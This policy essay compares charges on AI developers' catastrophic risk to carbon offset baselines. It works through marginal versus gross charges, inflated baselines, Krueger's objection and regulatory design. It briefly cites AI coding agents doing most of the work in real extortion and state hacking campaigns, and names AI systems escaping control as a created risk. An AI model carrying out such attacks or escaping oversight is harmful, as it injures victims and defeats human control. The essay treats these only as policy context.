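A false carbon credit lets a capped factory emit another tonne. If an AI developer understates what it owes under a charge, the government loses money, but nobody else automatically gains permission to create more risk. In that respect, an inflated AI baseline is more like a wasted subsidy than a false offset.

The analogy is much closer when a rule grants permission, as the companies' safety frameworks do. The same would be true if a regulator stopped issuing licences once total risk reached a limit, because each understated risk would leave room under the limit for another developer.

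### Inflation would be harder to detect

Researchers found inflated offset baselines largely by comparing projects with similar sites that earned no credits. An AI developer's claim about what would happen without it can't be checked this way, because no one can observe a world without that developer, and everyone hopes the catastrophe never happens, so there may be no outcomes to compare.

Ten years without a disaster would be only weak evidence that the true risk is 2% a year rather than 4.9%. The chance of getting through ten years without one is 82% at the lower risk and 61% at the higher.

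Smaller harms leave more evidence. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skill who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and extort them. By November, Anthropic had reported a state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. Investigators can count such attacks and try to identify which model the attackers used. But these cases also show how quickly a moving baseline could rise, because by the time of the second attack, the AI abilities used in the first would already have counted as existing tools.

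### Five developers with a 1% risk each

Five hypothetical developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or 4.9%.

If one of the five developers closed, the others would hire its staff and take over much of its business, which would add a total of 0.6 points to their risk. So 0.6 points of each developer's risk would arise anyway, and each developer adds only 0.4. With accurate baselines, the five charges together cover 2.0 points. If each developer persuades the regulator that 0.9 points would have arisen anyway, the charges cover 0.5.

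| Part of the total risk | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Charged | 0.5 |
| Uncharged because developers inflated their baselines | 1.5 |
| Uncharged even with honest baselines | 2.9 |
| Total | 4.9 |

Better auditors could recover the 1.5 points but not the 2.9, because that gap comes from the rule itself. Each developer's baseline assumes that the other four keep operating, but if all five closed, nobody would be left to take over their work and the whole 4.9 points would disappear.

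Offsets have no equivalent of this gap, because an offset trade with a true baseline adds nothing to total emissions. The offset record is therefore evidence about the 1.5 points but not the 2.9 points, which follow from arithmetic and would exist even if no offset had ever failed.

Inflated baselines also weaken the incentive to make models safer. Suppose the charge is $1 billion a point and a developer could halve its risk, from 1.0 to 0.5 points, by spending $350 million on safeguards. This would save it $500 million under a gross charge, or $400 million, the entire charge, with an honest baseline of 0.6. It would go ahead in either case. With an inflated baseline of 0.9, it would owe only $100 million to begin with, so the safeguards would cost more than they saved.

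A government could restore the incentive by paying developers whose risk fell below their baselines. But this would be an offset programme, because the government would be paying for reductions measured against an estimate of what would otherwise have happened.

Inflated baselines do even more damage if the government uses them to issue licences. Suppose a regulator stops issuing licences when the total counted risk reaches 2 points. If accurate baselines put each developer's counted risk at 0.4 points, the regulator would license five developers. If inflated baselines reduced that to 0.1 points, it would license 20, and their combined risk would be about 18%.

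### The case for charging only the difference

A counterfactual charge measures what one developer's decision changes. If the developer in the example closes, the world becomes 0.4 points safer, so charging it for a full point overstates the harm of staying open. An accurate charge gives the developer the right incentive when it decides whether to close, and can also pay for good safeguards, as the $350 million example shows.

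Subtracting the baseline also directs attention to new dangers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) argues that safety frameworks are especially valuable where a model does more than offer an alternative about as effective as existing tools. It would make little sense to count a chatbot's answer as added risk if it only repeats what library books already explain.

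*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes dangers that AI worsens, such as cyberattacks, from dangers that it creates, such as AI systems escaping control. Cyberattacks happened before modern AI, so a threshold should usually count only the increase due to AI. A world without advanced AI would have no escaped AI systems, so there is no baseline to subtract.

The most serious objection to a gross charge is that it could drive out careful developers. For example, a careful company might pose 1 point of risk, while a careless foreign competitor would add 1.5 points if it took over the same customers. If only the careful company has to pay the charge and closes as a result, total risk rises by half a point. Carbon offsets have the same problem, called leakage, when a factory sells its old boiler to a neighbour who keeps using it.

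The objection depends on the competitor not paying. If both pay the gross charge, the careless company owes $1.5 billion and the careful one $1 billion, so the charge favours the careful one. A government could apply the charge to everyone who sells in its market, wherever they are based, though the charge wouldn't cover models that people download for free. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can also attract customers and staff and prepare a company for later regulation.

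### Krueger's objection to marginal risk

David Krueger, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter The Real AI, thinks marginal risk makes unacceptable behaviour sound reasonable. He imagines a virus laboratory with security so poor that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month. The laboratory's conduct wouldn't become acceptable because another laboratory was equally careless.

He also doubts that the subtraction helps as much as companies need it to. With only three to ten leading developers, one developer's share of the risk should be roughly a third to a tenth of the total. If the total is an unacceptable chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is probably unacceptable too. A developer can also make each increase look small by taking smaller steps at the same overall speed. A limit on how fast risk may rise would stop a single developer from doing this, but ten companies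 that each added one point a month would still add about ten points a month in total.

One reader replied that dividing by three to ten is wrong when risks are high, because several developers could each cause the same catastrophe. In the reader's example, each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first to succeed has a 10% chance of making it safe. The chance of disaster is 89.3% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so the third adds only 2.9 percentage points.

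Krueger accepted that his estimate was too simple. The correction weakens his arithmetic but strengthens his case against using marginal risk in a rule. Charges on the three developers would cover less than 9 of the 89 points.

The same thing happens with five developers whose risks are independent, even if none would take over another's business. If each has a probability *q* of causing a catastrophe, each adds *q*(1 − *q*)<sup>4</sup> to the total probability.

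| Each developer's own risk | Total risk | Added by each developer (points) | Covered by all five charges (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 0.96 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 41% | 6.6 | 33 |
| 20% | 67% | 8.2 | 41 |
| 50% | 97% | 3.1 | 16 |

At low risks, the charges cover nearly all of the total risk. Once each of the five developers' risks passes 20%, the charges fall as the developers become more dangerous, even if every developer reports its risk accurately. In the last row, a catastrophe is almost certain, but each developer can correctly report that it adds about 3 percentage points to the total risk. Risks that share a cause, such as a flaw in a training method that every developer uses, would overlap more and produce the same effect at lower levels of risk.

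Another reader objected that nobody justifies building advanced AI in the way Krueger describes, and that developers who worry about the danger believe their involvement improves the odds of a good outcome. Krueger answered that he was criticising the use of marginal risk as an official concept, whatever individuals' motives were.

If a regulator charged each AI developer for the risk it adds compared with whoever would replace it, a developer safer than its replacement would have a negative charge, because it reduces total risk. The regulator would owe it money. But any developer can claim to be safer than its replacement, and a regulator would find that claim very hard to check. Five equally dangerous companies could each describe the other four as worse and ask for a payment.

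### One company's decision and a government's rule

Much of the disagreement comes from not specifying who is deciding. A company choosing alone whether to close can't change its competitors' risk, so it should look at the 0.4 points it adds. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis this way, as keeping in mind the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A government that can regulate all five developers can avoid those risks, so it should look at the full 4.9 points.

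The two views can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose each of the five developers provides $700 million of benefits that no competitor would replace, and each point of risk does $1 billion of expected harm. If the government assesses the developers one at a time, it should let every one stay open, because each provides more in benefits than the $400 million of expected harm it adds. If it assesses them together, it should close all five or make them safer, because they provide $3.5 billion of benefits and cause $4.9 billion of expected harm.

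Marginal risk may be a poor basis for a charge even where it is the right quantity for a decision. A company's board can use a rough private estimate of what competitors would do, and has some reason to be honest if it cares about the answer. Once money depends on the estimate, the company has a reason to overstate it. Offset developers probably made sensible private forecasts too, but some showed one set to the bank and another to the CDM Executive Board.

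A gross charge avoids this estimate, but it is harder to apply than a tax on emissions because nobody can measure a developer's total catastrophic risk the way an inspector can measure what comes out of a chimney. The developer would also still have a reason to understate its risk. If inspectors can test marginal risk directly but not absolute risk, a rule based on a narrow, well-defined comparison may be easier to enforce than a gross charge. These problems are a reason to base the charge on things an inspector can check, such as failed safety tests, missing safeguards and the number of people with access to a dangerous ability, even though these measure risk only roughly.

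### Predictions and how to check them

If a government adopts a counterfactual charge and lets developers propose their baselines, the offset record supports several predictions that outsiders could test.

| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will choose comparisons that make their models look safer | Their filings switch from dated baselines to competitors' models or undefined "existing tools" | They keep dated baselines when the rules let them switch |
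| Reported risk will bunch just below costly thresholds | Many results fall slightly under the line and few slightly over it | Results are spread evenly on both sides |
| Developers will tell regulators and investors different things | A company advertises a large lead but reports that its model adds little | Its filings and sales claims agree |
| Developers will rate competitors as more dangerous than they are | Their estimates exceed what the regulator finds when it tests those competitors | The estimates match the tests |
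| Developers will time releases to follow competitors | More launches come soon after a competitor has raised the baseline | Release dates don't change after the charge begins |

The predictions about choice of comparison and competitors are the safest, because neither depends on deliberate cheating. Both resemble things that happened repeatedly in offsets under rules that allowed them. The prediction about release dates is much less certain, because companies have many other reasons to launch early or late.

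Bunching was visible among Chinese wind farms because there were enough projects to show a pattern. Their reported returns were mostly below the 8% benchmark without credits and bunched just above it with them. With only five AI developers and a few releases a year, several results just below a threshold could be chance. However, the small number makes developers' estimates of their competitors easier to check. Five companies can make only 20 estimates of one another, and a regulator with access to all five could check every one.

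Some evidence counts against the first prediction. OpenAI compares biological risks with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic gives the models of 2023 as an example baseline for one of its thresholds, although later baselines would make their models look less dangerous. But neither company pays a charge that depends on its baseline, so a better test would come after a rule imposed one.

### Choosing a baseline for an AI charge

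A regulator could set one public baseline for all developers so that no company could pick the most flattering comparison, just as Verra's newer forest rules stop landowners from picking a reference region. This would work less well if the regulator relied on the developers' own figures, or if the government wanted its own AI companies to win. Host governments that hope to sell credits have a similar conflict of interest when they propose baselines under the Paris rules.

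The regulator would also have to decide whether the baseline moves. A one-off charge on each model's increase over the best model already on sale can work. In the earlier series of five releases, each model lets two more teams succeed, so the developers together pay for the whole rise from 28 to 38. But attackers can use the models every year. If the charge is annual and the baseline includes everything already on sale, nobody pays the following year, even though 38 teams can still succeed.

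A frozen baseline fixes this and removes any reward for raising the baseline through new releases, but it can count the same danger several times. The increases from the five releases, measured against the models of 2023, add up to 130 teams. If attackers need only the best model, the true increase is 30, and the regulator could divide those 30 among the five developers. For accidents, where each developer usually causes separate harm, the regulator should count each developer's increase in full.

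A frozen baseline also becomes harder to measure over time. Testers may lose access to old models, and by 2035 few people will be able to say what an attacker could have done with only the tools of 2023. The regulator should therefore run the comparison tests early and keep both the tests and the results.

A falling baseline would start with an allowance and reduce it to zero on a fixed schedule. If an accurate allowance of 0.6 points fell by 0.2 each year, a developer that still posed 1 point of risk would pay the full gross charge from the fourth year. An inflated allowance of 0.9 that fell by 0.3 each year would also reach zero in the fourth year, but would save the developer another 0.6 points' worth of charges in total. The schedule therefore limits how much a developer can gain from an inflated starting allowance. However, the true baseline need not fall on schedule, and may rise as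 competitors advance. A government that used a falling baseline should therefore describe it as temporary relief from a gross charge.

The strictest option that still allows subtraction is a default baseline of zero. The developer would pay for all its risk unless it could show that a specific part would have arisen anyway, for example because an equally capable model was already free to download and gave attackers the same help. The regulator could test both models itself.

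Experience with the CDM suggests that putting the burden of proof on AI developers would not be enough. Carbon project developers also had to prove that their projects were additional, and they learned to produce the right documents. An AI regulator would need to set a high standard of evidence, choose the testers, and compare the developer's claims with what the developer told investors. It could also adopt the Paris mechanism's deduction for uncertainty and let the developer subtract only the lowest plausible baseline. If the evidence put the baseline between 0.3 and 0.9 points, the developer could subtract 0.3. For most catastrophic risks the range would probably start at zero, so the developer could not subtract anything.

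Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry already put much of this burden on developers. Anthropic calls for each developer to make a strong argument that its systems won't significantly increase the chance of catastrophe, and says it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether the argument is good enough. A government could apply the same standard to any baseline a developer wanted to subtract. If this threatened to close a careful company while an uncharged foreign competitor stayed open, the government could give the company a fixed, published amount of relief that didn't depend on its account of what competitors would do.
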